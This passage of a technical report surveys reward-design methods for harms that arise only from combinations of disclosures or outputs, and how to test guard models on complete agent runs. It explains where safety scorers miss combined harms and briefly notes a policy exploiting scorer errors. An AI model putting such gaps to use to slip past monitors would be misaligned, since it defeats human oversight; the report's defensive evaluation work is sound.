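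They also state a theorem that Shapley rewards leave the best policy unchanged, as expected, since the rewards for each response still add up to the same total. However, widely used algorithms such as PPO normally credit a token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later, on the assumption that a choice cannot change earlier rewards. Shapley values violate this assumption because adding *b* changes the penalty on *a* from 0 to −5, so the update for *b* includes only half of the harm.

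In the running example, −5 still outweighs the 3 that *b* is worth. If the harm were 5 instead of 10, *b* would earn 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 after *a*, and training would encourage *b* even though it lowers the net value of the response from 3 to 1. Marginal gains don't have this problem, because later steps cannot change them.

Exact Shapley values take little computation when the reward is the best score among the parts. Ai and colleagues use them for responses that list several suggestions. If the suggestions are worth 5, 4 and 3, ordinary GRPO starts from a reward of 5 for each. Their method starts from 7.5, 4.5 and 3, which are the Shapley values multiplied by the number of suggestions, so a weak suggestion no longer benefits fully from a strong one. Computing these rewards for K suggestions takes on the order of K² operations. The method beat ordinary GRPO on summarisation, code suggestion and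 film recommendation with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The same shortcut works for a redundant harm, such as one secret told twice, where the total harm equals the worst single disclosure. It doesn't work for a conjunctive harm, where each disclosure scores zero on its own.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing a noisy score among individual tokens can amplify the noise, so they divide it among sentences first. Their method replaces one sentence at a time with alternatives and records how the reward changes. This can detect a conjunctive harm, since replacing either *a* or *b* removes it. A redundant harm is harder to detect, because replacing one copy of the secret leaves the other in place. The method also gives every sentence a positive fraction of the total score, so a harmful sentence gets positive credit whenever that score is positive.

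### Combinations that training rarely samples

Better credit assignment doesn't help if the harmful combination never appears in the samples. Suppose the policy releases *a* in 1 response in 100 and *b*, independently, in 1 response in 100. Both then appear in 1 response in 10,000, so about 1 in 625 groups of 16 responses contains the combination. When only one of the facts appears, it earns 3 with no penalty, and the update makes it more likely.

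A larger penalty gives each case more weight in training, but it doesn't make cases more frequent. In GRPO, even the weight of a lone outlier stays the same, because it gets the same score whatever the size of the penalty. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, add that harsher penalties usually lower average performance, and that the problem gets worse as training succeeds, because there are fewer direct updates against bad outputs as they become rarer.

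Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce the outputs that the policy should avoid. At each training step, the algorithm:

- samples responses from the policy and updates it with REINFORCE, as usual;
- samples responses from the second model and reweights them towards a target distribution proportional to π(y) × exp(−βF(y)), which favours responses that have a low reward but are still plausible for the policy;
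- lowers the policy's probability of those reweighted responses;
- trains the second model to match the target more closely, which changes as the policy changes.

With the two rare facts and β = 2, the pair's share of the target distribution is about 23%, compared with 0.01% under the policy. If the second model matched the target exactly, 98.6% of groups of 16 would contain at least one case.

Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a small model that completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then barely reduced it further, while RePULSe continued to reduce it at about the same average reward.

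They then trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, with responses of up to 20 and 100 tokens. At low rates of bad outputs, RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the baselines between average reward and the rate of bad outputs. It made half as many policy updates, since half of the samples went to the second model. However, the policies were close to convergence, and when they were allowed to move further from their starting point, the baselines did better because they made more updates.

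The second model also has to find bad outputs before it can learn to produce more of them. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder when the starting policy is already well trained. For a combined harm, a developer could make the search easier by prompting for each fact separately and mixing those prompts, or by adding known harmful pairs to the second model's training data.

### Submodular reinforcement learning

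Researchers classify non-additive rewards by how the parts interact. A reward function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, and supermodular if a part adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one.

A harm that grows when facts are combined is supermodular. In the example, *b* adds 0 to the harm alone and 10 after *a*. The negative of this harm is submodular, and the reward stays submodular when the fixed worth of each fact is added, so *b* adds 3 to the reward alone and −7 after *a*. For redundant harms, and for the false claim with its correction, the harm is submodular and the reward is supermodular.

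Prajapat and colleagues developed their method for submodular rewards such as the area a drone surveys, where flying over the same place twice adds nothing. Their algorithm, SubPO, runs the policy for a full run, records F after every step, and computes the marginal gains. It then weights each action by the gains that follow it, minus a baseline, and updates the policy.

They also prove that, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm for the general problem can guarantee a policy within any constant factor of the best one, even when every action has a predictable result. This is a worst-case result, but training can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even on small problems. If *b* were worth 4 instead of 3, a policy with independent choices that started at p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 would settle on releasing *a* for a reward of 3 and never reach the reward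 of 4.

A guarantee is possible when the interactions are weak. The curvature c measures how much a part's gain can shrink as others join it:

c = 1 − (smallest gain from a part in any context) / (gain from that part alone)

SubPO then achieves at least (1 − c) times the best possible reward if the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action and F is monotone, meaning that adding a part never lowers the reward. In the privacy example, adding *b* after *a* lowers the reward by 7, so F is not monotone. The formula gives c = 1 + 7/3, which is outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem requires.

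Requiring a monotone reward is a serious restriction for safety, because releasing one more fact can then never lower a response's score. With no limit on the number of facts, the best policy releases everything. If every response had to contain exactly two facts, a developer could make the reward monotone by adding a bonus for each fact. With a bonus of 17, a harmless pair scores 40, a matched pair scores 30 and c is ½. The theorem then guarantees a reward of only 20, while even a policy that always releases a matched pair gets 30.

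The gradient formula doesn't need monotonicity, and it worked well in experiments. Prajapat and colleagues compared SubPO with ordinary reinforcement learning that scored each state as if it were the only one visited. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests, the ordinary agent stayed over one dense area, while SubPO covered several. In a racing game that rewarded the amount of track seen, the ordinary agent stopped near the start, while SubPO learned to drive the course. In a building with two rooms, a version of SubPO without memory explored mostly one room, while a version that tracked its history learned to visit the other.

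*Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (Anand, Banerjee and Ali, 2025) reduces the computation the method needs by discarding steps that add little once the algorithm has kept certain others. That works for overlapping camera views, but it could remove the evidence of a harm. If a response releases *a*, *b* and *c* and the algorithm keeps *a*, the paper's formula scores *b* at 0 and *c* at 10. The algorithm discards low-scoring steps first, so it would discard *b*, the step that completes the harmful pair.

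### Global reinforcement learning

*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) replaces the non-additive reward with a sequence of additive ones. In each round, the algorithm builds an additive reward that equals the true reward for the current response and never exceeds it for any other. An ordinary solver then finds the best response under the additive reward, which becomes the current response in the next round. When results are predictable and the solver is exact, the true reward never falls from one round to the next.

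For a submodular reward, each part's additive score is its marginal gain when parts are added in some order that starts with those in the current response. Suppose the current response releases all four facts, in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. Their scores are 3, −7, 3 and −7, which add up to the true value of −8. The solver keeps *a* and *c*, for a reward of 6, and no other response does better. These scores are equivalent to fixed penalties of 0 for each postcode and 10 for each birth date, which would lead the model to withhold a birth date from a user who needed only that. They cause no problem here because they apply to one request and the algorithm recalculates them in every round.

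The method can still get stuck. Suppose the user needs only *b* and the current response gives only *a*. The order must start with *a*, so *b* scores −7 and the solver doesn't switch to it, although *b* alone would be worth 3. The method can also get stuck when rewards are supermodular. If stopping the pump and closing the valve together were worth 5, each instruction would still score −10 from a response that gives neither, so the method would never try both.

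Any reward on sets is the sum of a submodular and a supermodular part, so the algorithm applies to any such reward if the developer can find that split. The guarantees are narrower because they again require monotone rewards. After one round, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most k times that reward for a submodular function of curvature k. For a supermodular function, the factor is

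(2k − k²) / (1 − k)

This reaches 1 when k is about 0.38, and at that value and above, the bound allows a reward of zero. De Santi and colleagues also prove a limit for rewards that combine both kinds of interaction. If the supermodular part has curvature k, then for some problems no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − k of the best reward, unless P = NP.

The algorithm did better in experiments than these bounds suggest. De Santi and colleagues tested it on grids of 400 cells against an additive policy, the best policy for a simple sum of single-cell rewards. The algorithm came close to the optimum on a task of choosing where to take measurements. It also beat the additive policy on a task with 10% random movement that rewarded both wide coverage and certain combinations of cells.

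The experiment closest to this report's question gave a bonus for covering the grid without entering any unsafe cell. This reward is not monotone, and the algorithm again beat the additive policy. But each unsafe cell was dangerous on its own, and entering a second one carried no further penalty, so the experiment tested a redundant harm rather than a conjunctive one.

### Adding memory to the state

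Ordinary algorithms can also handle a non-additive reward if the state records enough of the past. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) start with an objective f that depends on all the step rewards together, such as their minimum. They use the telescoping identity again, replacing each reward with the change it makes in f. They also add a memory h to the state so that this change depends only on h and the current reward. They prove that, for every policy, the expected total of the new rewards equals the expected value of f.

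When the objective is the minimum score, the first reward is the first score, and each later reward is min(0, score − h), where h is the lowest earlier score. The scores 0, −10, 0 and −10 become the rewards 0, −10, 0 and 0. These add up to exactly the minimum, −10, whereas PURE approximates the minimum with weights. This method only has to store h, but other objectives need more memory. Storing every past reward always works, but the state then grows with the run.

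A postcode and a birth date each earn a reward of 3, so a function of the rewards alone cannot distinguish a matched pair from a harmless one. The developer would have h record which facts have been revealed, and the same proof would apply. Two bits per person are enough, or 2,000 bits for 1,000 people. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes a similar device, the reward machine, which turns history-dependent rewards into ordinary ones by adding a small automaton to the state to track progress. For one person, the automaton would have four states (neither fact, postcode, birth date, both) and would apply a penalty of 10 on entering the last.

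Another approach keeps the same rewards but changes how the algorithm combines them. The usual calculation of value adds the current reward to the discounted value of what follows. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) shows that many other rules for combining rewards have a similar recursive form.

Nägele and colleagues tested their method on a simulated moon landing with a penalty on the craft's top speed. It balanced landing score and top speed better than penalising squared speed at every step. They also trained trading agents on the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its variability. Training on the exact ratio gave 13.33 in the training years, compared with 10.51 for the usual step-by-step approximation. In the test years the two scored 0.51 and 0.53, so optimising the exact objective brought no benefit on new data.

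In all these methods, enough value can outweigh a harm. For example, a response worth 12 that identifies one person still scores 2 after the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on harm, but *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual version limits only the expected total harm. The paper's alternative estimates the lowest safety margin that the policy will reach and caps the value of each action at that estimate, so extra task reward cannot compensate for a predicted violation. This method led to almost no violations on simulated control tasks. To use it for privacy, the developer would again need a state that records which facts have already been revealed.

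### Applying the methods to language models

Developers already train language models on whole-response scores, so a non-additive penalty requires no new algorithm. There is much less evidence for the refinements. The RePULSe experiments used models of at most 1 billion parameters, and the Shapley methods improved general quality scores. Prajapat and colleagues mention transformers, the networks behind language models, only in a footnote, as one way to give a policy memory. De Santi, Nägele and Rao, each with colleagues, worked with grids, simulated vehicles and robots, or share prices. None of these papers reports training a language model against a harm that comes only from a combination of parts of a response.

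Global reinforcement learning assumes that the effect of each action is known. Text generation meets this assumption, at least until a user or a tool replies, because writing a token just appends it to the prefix. But the method's solver finds the exact best policy for a small grid in every round. With a language model, each round would be a training run with an approximate result, so the guarantee of steady improvement would no longer hold.

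These methods must also recognise the parts. A postcode may span several tokens, or the assistant may describe the street without giving the code. If the detector misses the description, the response still receives the reward for the disclosure without the penalty, so training will make such descriptions more common.

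## Training on several outputs scored together

A penalty on a whole response cannot capture harm that arises only from several responses combined, because the algorithm scores each response separately. A set-level reward, a single score for several separately generated outputs, is meant to capture that kind of harm.

Suppose many drivers ask an assistant which of two equally good roads to take out of town. Neither answer is harmful by itself. The harm comes when drivers get the same answer and crowd onto one road. If the assistant recommends road A with probability p, independently for each driver, two drivers get the same answer with probability

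p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.82 when p is 0.9. It is lowest at p = 0.5, where half of all pairs match.

### Linear rewards and quadratic harms

A fixed reward gives each answer the same score whatever the other drivers hear. If A scores r_A and B scores r_B, the average reward is p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B, which is a straight line in p. The table compares two such rewards with the chance of a match.

| Probability of A | Chance that two drivers match | Average reward, A = 1 and B = 1 | Average reward, A = 1 and B = 0.8 |
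|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

A straight line is highest at one end unless it is flat. Training on unequal scores therefore leads every driver to take the same road, which is the worst result, while training on equal scores does not favor 0.5 over 0.9.

The same holds for any number of possible responses. The average reward, Σ π(y)F(y), is linear in the policy's probabilities. The average harm from pairs is Σ π(y)π(y′)H(y, y′), where H(y, y′) is the harm when one user gets y and another gets y′. This is quadratic because each term multiplies two probabilities.

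Fixed scores can prevent some harms between outputs. In the earlier case of two users who pool facts about one person, the chance that they get different facts is 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model gives the postcode. This is zero when the model always gives the same fact, so scoring the postcode slightly higher leads to a safe policy. Fixed scores fail when the safest policy is a mixture of outputs.

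### Penalties for leaving a reference model

One objection is that developers rarely maximise reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the policy as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies times a strength β. With the penalty, the best policy can lie between the endpoints, because it gives each answer a probability proportional to

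reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model recommends A 90% of the time and β is 1. The odds of A are then 9 × exp(r_A − r_B), so a fixed reward can produce the 50:50 split if B's reward exceeds A's by log 9, or about 2.2.

But the roads are equally good, so B isn't worth 2.2 more than A. The developer has to calculate that gap from the reference model, the penalty strength β and the target, which itself depends on the harm caused by pairs of recommendations. If the reference model were already at 50:50, the same gap would send 90% of drivers to B, and the chance of a match would rise from 0.5 to 0.82. Halving β with the original reference model has the same effect. Rewording the question may also change how often the reference model recommends A, so each prompt could need its own gap.

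An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading out its probabilities, is equivalent to the same penalty with a uniform reference. In the two-answer model with equal rewards, it gives each answer a probability of exactly 0.5. But real responses are long, and a policy can collect the bonus by varying its wording while still recommending A to everyone. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that entropy bonuses often vary single tokens without producing different overall approaches.

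### How alike a trained model's answers are

Training on single answers can make a model repeat itself even when several answers are acceptable. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical cases, each with a list of plausible diagnoses, using a reward that checked one diagnosis at a time. They sampled three independent answers per case and measured how many were different. The model scored 0.62, where 1 means all three differ and 0.33 means they are identical. A version also trained to state its confidence scored 0.50.

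The model could still produce the alternatives. When Puri and colleagues prompted the first version to list several diagnoses in one response, diversity rose to 0.99. Training it to write such lists raised diversity to 1.00 and the share of correct diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79, but the first diagnosis on the list was correct less often than a single answer had been (0.42 against 0.50).

Such a list does not help the drivers. Two patients with the same symptoms can receive the same three diagnoses in the same order, so variety within a response is not evidence that responses differ from each other. The figures also come from a single base model, so they do not measure how similar different companies' models are.

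### Set reinforcement learning

Hamid and colleagues gave the name set reinforcement learning to training that maximises the average of

f(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

where the policy writes n outputs independently for the same prompt and f scores them together. For two drivers, f could be −1 if the recommendations match and 0 if they differ.

The gradient comes from the same argument as for a single response. The probability of the whole set is the product of the outputs' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

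gradient = average of (f(y₁, …, yₙ) − b) × Σ gradient of log π(yᵢ)

Here b is a baseline, usually the average score of a set. All n outputs get the same multiplier, so credit is shared.

Suppose p is 0.9, which makes the average score −0.82. When both drivers hear A, the multiplier is −1 + 0.82 = −0.18, and the update makes A less likely. When one hears A and the other B, the multiplier is +0.82 for both, so A gets positive credit even though the assistant recommends it too often. But A is paired with another A 90% of the time, so its average credit is −0.08, while B's is +0.72. Training lowers p until it reaches 0.5, where the two averages are equal.

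Hamid and colleagues use the name only for scores that no fixed reward on single outputs can replace. The average of individual rewards doesn't qualify, because ordinary training already maximises it. The drivers' score qualifies. When everyone hears A, the score is −1, so a replacement would have to give A a reward of −1, and the same is true of B. A 50:50 policy would then have an average reward of −1, but its true score is −0.5.

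A single-output reward exists if it may change with the policy. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) point out that one can always score an output by the average score of the sets it would join. At p = 0.9, that gives −0.9 to A and −0.1 to B. If the developer froze these scores, training would move every driver to B and keep them there. The scores have to be recalculated as the policy changes, which is in effect what set reinforcement learning does.

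### Crediting one output in a set

A direct version of the method takes a lot of compute, because each gradient estimate needs several complete sets of outputs for one prompt. Orney and colleagues instead reuse the same outputs in many sets. They sample N outputs and form either all subsets of size n or a random selection of them. They score each subset and subtract the average score across subsets. Each output's credit, which they call the marginal set advantage, is the average of these differences over the subsets that contain it.

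If seven of eight drivers are sent to A and one to B, and n = 2, then 21 of the 28 pairs match and the average score is −0.75. Six of the seven pairs that contain a given driver sent to A match, so that driver's credit is −0.86 + 0.75 = −0.11. The driver sent to B is in no matching pair and gets a credit of +0.75. An ordinary algorithm can then use these credits in place of its own advantages. Orney and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is correct on average, apart from a constant factor. N must be larger than n, because if they were equal there would be only one set, its score would equal the average, and every credit would be zero.

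The credits are also zero if all eight drivers hear A. At p = 0.9 this happens in 43% of groups, and at p = 0.99 in 92%. This method therefore helps little once a policy has nearly collapsed onto one answer, so it is better to apply it before the collapse.

*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) keeps the marginal set advantage but changes how a set is scored. The model writes several attempts at a problem, then reads a set of those attempts and uses it to write several final answers. The set's score is the average reward of those answers, so a wrong attempt that contains a useful idea can still earn credit. The method needs no separate measure of diversity. Each final answer is trained in the ordinary way, on its own reward.

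*CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with outputs that belong to one response. At the social media company Xiaohongshu, a language model rewrites a user's search as five queries. Each query retrieves advertisements, and all the advertisements compete in one auction. The company observes one result for all five queries. Crediting each query with that result would be correct on average, but would not show which queries helped.

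Cheng and colleagues therefore estimate what every subset of the five queries would have earned, and use Shapley values to divide the credit among the queries. Running the auction for all 31 non-empty subsets during training would be too slow, so a frozen scoring model makes the estimates from search results that the system retrieved once and stored. The method then raises or lowers each query's advantage by amounts that sum to zero.

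Rules that need less computation would score each query alone, or the full set with one query missing. Cheng and colleagues prove that for sets of four or more queries, these scores and the score of the full set are together not enough to determine the Shapley values. With four queries, the scores cover each query alone and every triple, but no pairs, so they could not directly show which pairs are harmful.

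The two approaches compare an output with different alternatives. The marginal set advantage averages over the other outputs that the policy generated for the same prompt. Shapley values are calculated from one actual set by considering what would happen if some of its outputs were absent. If three drivers hear A, A and B, and a matching pair adds 1 unit of harm, each A gets a Shapley value of −0.5 and B gets 0. The marginal set advantage suits separate users better because it estimates the gradient of the average harm and doesn't require guessing what a partial set would have done.

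### Harms that need three outputs

Scoring pairs of outputs takes less compute than scoring larger sets, and it is enough when each harm comes from two outputs together. Pairwise penalties can be wrong when a harm requires three. In the earlier example, an employee can be identified only from three facts together, at a harm of 10. If three users each receive one fact and pool what they know, a developer might apply a penalty of a third of 10 for every pair of users whose facts differ. Three different facts would then receive the correct total penalty of 10. But if two users receive the department and the third receives the job title, two pairs differ, and the penalty is 6.7 even though the set is harmless.

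No other choice of pair penalties works. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that no sum of single and pairwise terms reproduces a reward for a joint result of three or more parts. Amounts that depend on only one or two parts cancel in the three-way interaction term, so any such sum makes that term zero, but for the employee it is 10.

Lin and colleagues needed such a reward for models that answer questions about large photographs. In one photograph, a woman holds up a smartphone, and edited versions replace it with a calculator or a television remote. A model that always answers "smartphone" without looking closely is right on one version, and a reward for that version alone cannot tell guessing from reading. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ as the probabilities of answering each version correctly, their method maximises

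p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + λp₁p₂p₃

The last term is the joint reward for getting all three right. In the gradient, it multiplies the credit for the first version by 1 + λp₂p₃, so a correct answer to that version counts for more when the model also tends to get the other two right. If the model never gets one of the other two right, the extra credit is zero.

Unlike the sets in Poly-EPO and SPIRAL, these outputs answer different inputs. Harmful combinations can also span prompts. If one user asks for a postcode on Monday and another asks for a birth date on Thursday, eight answers to Monday's question would never contain the harmful pair. A developer would have to build sets across prompts, as Lin and colleagues do, and choose which prompts belong together. Their results suggest that this choice matters. Accuracy on complete sets at the highest resolution was 63.3% with the proper sets, 58.7% with no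 joint reward, and 57.3% when they calculated the joint credit from photographs of unrelated questions.

### What the experiments rewarded

These experiments rewarded accuracy, diversity, coverage or advertising value. None trained a model to avoid harm, so the claim that the same methods would reduce harms between outputs is an inference.

Hamid and colleagues score a set of outputs by multiplying its average reward by its diversity, and call this a polychromic objective. They tested it on small simulated worlds and puzzles, using sets of four, and report higher success rates and wider coverage when the policy had several attempts. Their procedure restarts the environment from intermediate states, which is impossible in many real settings.

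Poly-EPO applies the same objective to language models. A second model groups the sampled solutions by strategy, and a set's diversity is the number of different strategies divided by the number of solutions. Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with eight solutions per problem. The chance that at least one of k attempts was right rose by up to 20% on the test sets. With ordinary GRPO, the model did worse than it had before training when given as few as 32 attempts, and adding a separate diversity bonus for each solution did not prevent this. On two simpler tasks with unlimited valid methods, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO.

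SPIRAL's training used a similar Qwen model and the same amount of computation as the GRPO baseline. Hamid and colleagues report up to 11 times better scaling efficiency when the model makes parallel attempts, and up to 15% higher performance when it also combines those attempts.

The ViRA results are more mixed than the headline comparison. At the highest resolution, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% on complete sets with the joint reward and 59.3% with GRPO on each version separately. At one megapixel, GRPO scored higher, with 50.2% against 46.9%. It also scored much higher on real photographs at that resolution (66.2% against 49.6%), although it used about twice as many tokens. Lin and colleagues also trained on sets of three short texts, where the joint reward added less than a point. With eight texts per set, the model answered 81.4% of sets completely, up from 73.4%. For sets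 larger than three, they replaced the full product with an average over triples, because a product of many probabilities is too small to guide training.

CASI has the only test on live users. In a seven-day test on a tenth of the traffic, the trained model raised the main measure of advertiser value by 3.51% over the production system. CASI compared the ways of dividing credit only offline, by replaying the auction for held-out searches after five training runs with each rule.

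| Training | Average value of the five queries |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.32 |
| Same credit for every query | 43.30 |
| Each query scored alone | 55.00 |
| CASI | 66.70 |

Both simpler rules left the model worse than before. Shared credit gives the right gradient on average, so noise is one likely cause. Another is that the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the frozen scoring model used for training. CASI's credits agreed only loosely with Shapley values from the replayed auction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.42 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.39 for scoring each query alone. With a second version of the scoring model, CASI had no advantage on this measure.

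### Using set scores against harm

Some of these objectives would be unsafe to use unchanged. Suppose four correct solutions all use the same strategy. Their average reward is 1 and their diversity is 0.25, so the polychromic score, which is the product of the two, is 0.25. If one is replaced by a wrong solution that uses a new strategy, the score rises to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a new approach that fails today may work later. But if the fourth output scored zero because it was dangerous, training on this score would make dangerous outputs more likely. A developer would have to subtract a separate penalty for harm, large enough to outweigh the gain from diversity.

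Each set also needs a harm score. For the drivers, a program can compare the recommendations. For other harms, a reward model would have to read all the outputs in a set together, and eight outputs form 28 pairs, 56 triples or 70 sets of four. *RecoAtlas* (Aouali, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to train such a scorer. The scorer reads a shopping request and a complete set of products, such as a guitar with a tuner, strings and a case. It learns to rank sets based on real purchases above copies in which some products have been changed. The products all appear in one report, so the method does not yet score outputs across users. It could still apply to privacy, by training a scorer to distinguish a matched postcode and birth date from the same postcode with a stranger's birth date.

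SPIRAL suggests a different scorer. A second model could read the answers given to several users and try to identify someone, with its success as the penalty on the set. The model writing the answers would then learn to make them hard to combine, while the second model learned to combine them. Hamid and colleagues describe how to train separate models for the two stages, but their models work towards the same goal rather than against each other.

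The size of the set limits which harms the score can cover. If a road jams only when more than 600 of 1,000 drivers take it, no pair of answers causes a jam by itself, and sampling sets of 601 answers is impractical. Penalising matching pairs is a reasonable substitute because it also spreads the drivers out, but the developer has to guess the size of the penalty. If road A is better by 0.2 and the penalty for each match is 1, the best policy recommends A 55% of the time. If the penalty is 0.1, it recommends A to everyone.

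Training may also be the wrong tool when the options are known in advance. Ordinary software can choose between two roads at random without changing the model. For small groups, it can do better by storing its last answer and alternating. Two drivers in a row then never get the same road, whereas independent answers match at least half the time. Alternating makes almost no difference for 1,000 drivers, because about half of all pairs get the same road with either method. Set-level training is more useful when nobody has listed the options, as with free-form advice that many people may follow at once.

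## Checking a scorer on complete agent runs

All the training methods above need a scorer that detects harmful combinations. High overall accuracy is weak evidence that a scorer does this, because most runs in the test set may contain a step that is harmful on its own. A developer can test for combinations with a small set of runs built from the same parts. The table uses the facts of the privacy example, in which *a* matches *b* but not *d*.

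| Run | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| *a* alone, and *b* alone | Pass | The scorer penalises a whole type of fact |
| *a*, then *b* | Flag | It reads steps separately, or has not learned the pair |
| *b*, then *a* | Flag | It has learned only one order |
| *a*, then *d* | Pass | It reacts to any postcode with any birth date |
| *a*, 20 harmless steps, *b* | Flag | It no longer takes *a* into account |
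| *a*, the same 20 steps, *d* | Pass | It reacts to the length of the run or to the extra steps |

A person or a trusted model should first confirm the correct results, as in the subset test, and judge each order separately where order matters. The two long runs should be compared with each other, because every extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If a scorer flags both, the harmless steps may be the cause.

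### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

The developer then sets the cut-off so that the scorer flags at most, say, 1% of a separate set of harmless runs. The limit has to apply to whole runs because a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of steps, with independent errors, would flag 39% of harmless 50-step runs. Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes many runs. If a scorer flags none of 3,000 harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1% (at 95% confidence).

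The main result is the percentage of harmful combinations the scorer flags, counting only those whose parts each pass alone at the same cut-off. A scorer that reads each step alone and flags a run for its worst step will score 0%, however accurate it is on other harms. The developer should also report how many combinations qualified, because a scorer that flags many individual parts leaves few combinations to test.

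Detection alone isn't enough to judge a scorer. A scorer that flags every postcode that appears with a birth date catches all the matched pairs. It exceeds the false-alarm limit only if the harmless runs include mismatched pairs, which may be rare in ordinary traffic. The share of families with every result correct is therefore a useful second figure, and it is zero for this scorer.

Many studies instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three harmful runs have suspicion scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless runs have scores of 5 and 2. The harmful run scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect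 ranking gives 1.

A scorer can have a high AUC even if it fails completely on harms that come from a combination of steps. Suppose 90% of the harmful runs in a test contain a step that is harmful alone, and the scorer ranks all of these runs above every harmless run. In the other 10%, the harm comes from a combination of steps, and the scorer ranks these runs against harmless ones no better than chance. The AUC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

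### Test data that a scorer can pass without memory

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model for household robots to read one camera image and one proposed action and judge whether the action is risky. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip is safe, and so is watering the plant when there is no power strip. The test data vary the hazard and the action separately, much as the subset test does, but both are always in the same input, so the test leaves out combinations across steps.

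The researchers also tested guards on tasks with several steps, where the guard still judges each image and action separately. In their published example, a robot has to clean a sink that has an electric blender in it. It puts soap on a sponge, proposes to wipe the sink, moves the blender out and then wipes the sink. Only the first attempt at wiping is labeled "risky". The two wiping actions are identical, but the image shows the blender in the sink only the first time, so a guard can tell them apart without memory. Runs like this cannot show whether a scorer combines evidence from different steps. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guard can miss a hazard outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove. A scorer with memory could use an earlier image of the stove.

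The task was hard even within one step. On 329 real photographs, the 4-billion-parameter guard was right 54.3% of the time, and the best model tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was right 58.4% of the time. Since 179 of the 329 cases are risky, answering "risky" every time would score 54.4%. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the same cases. Gemini-2.5-Pro's errors were mainly false alarms, as it labeled 83.3% of the harmless cases risky.

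StepGuard's training data have a different gap. Zheng and colleagues label every action safe or unsafe, and they build groups of three runs that are identical up to the unsafe action. The agent takes that action in one run, refuses in another, and continues by a safe route in the third. A separate run uses the same tools for a harmless task, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as unsafe.

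These groups hold the earlier steps fixed and change the action, like comparing *a* then *b* with *a* then *c* in the privacy example. A scorer could separate the two by penalising every birth date, without using the earlier step. The earlier step matters only if the data also include the same action after different prefixes, such as *b* after *a* and *b* after *c*.

StepGuard's accuracy was 95.7% and 73.8% on two benchmarks that test single actions in context. Its average of 84.8% was higher than GPT-5.4's 81.3%. The researchers gave more training weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard judged less accurately, which narrowed the gap between the two accuracies from 13.0 to 8.0 points. None of these figures measures accuracy on harmful combinations of actions separately from accuracy on actions that are unsafe on their own.

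### Which step the label marks

When steps combine to cause harm, it is not obvious which one to label. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) marks the earliest action that would cause a concrete harm if the agent carried it out. In its example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Each action looks routine, and the harm occurs when the agent creates the link. By the same rule, the label for *a* then *b* falls on *b*. However, the labelling guidelines ask for the earliest action that "independently crosses the safety boundary" given the evidence so far, and a reviewer who took "independently" strictly might not mark *b* at all, since it is harmless alone. *DreamGuard* also leaves a run out of its timing results if reviewers cannot identify a clear boundary, which could remove some cases where harm builds up gradually.

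DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run and updates it after every action, rather than rereading the whole run at each step. It uses the summary to predict both the risk that the next action is itself harmful and the risk that harm is building up. The training target for the second risk is 1 at the harmful step and the step just before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at any earlier step.

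These targets depend on how far a step is from the harm, not on how much it contributed. Suppose an agent releases *a*, takes three harmless steps and then releases *b*. The harmless steps get targets of 0.26, 0.51 and 1, while *a*, which made the harm possible, gets 0.

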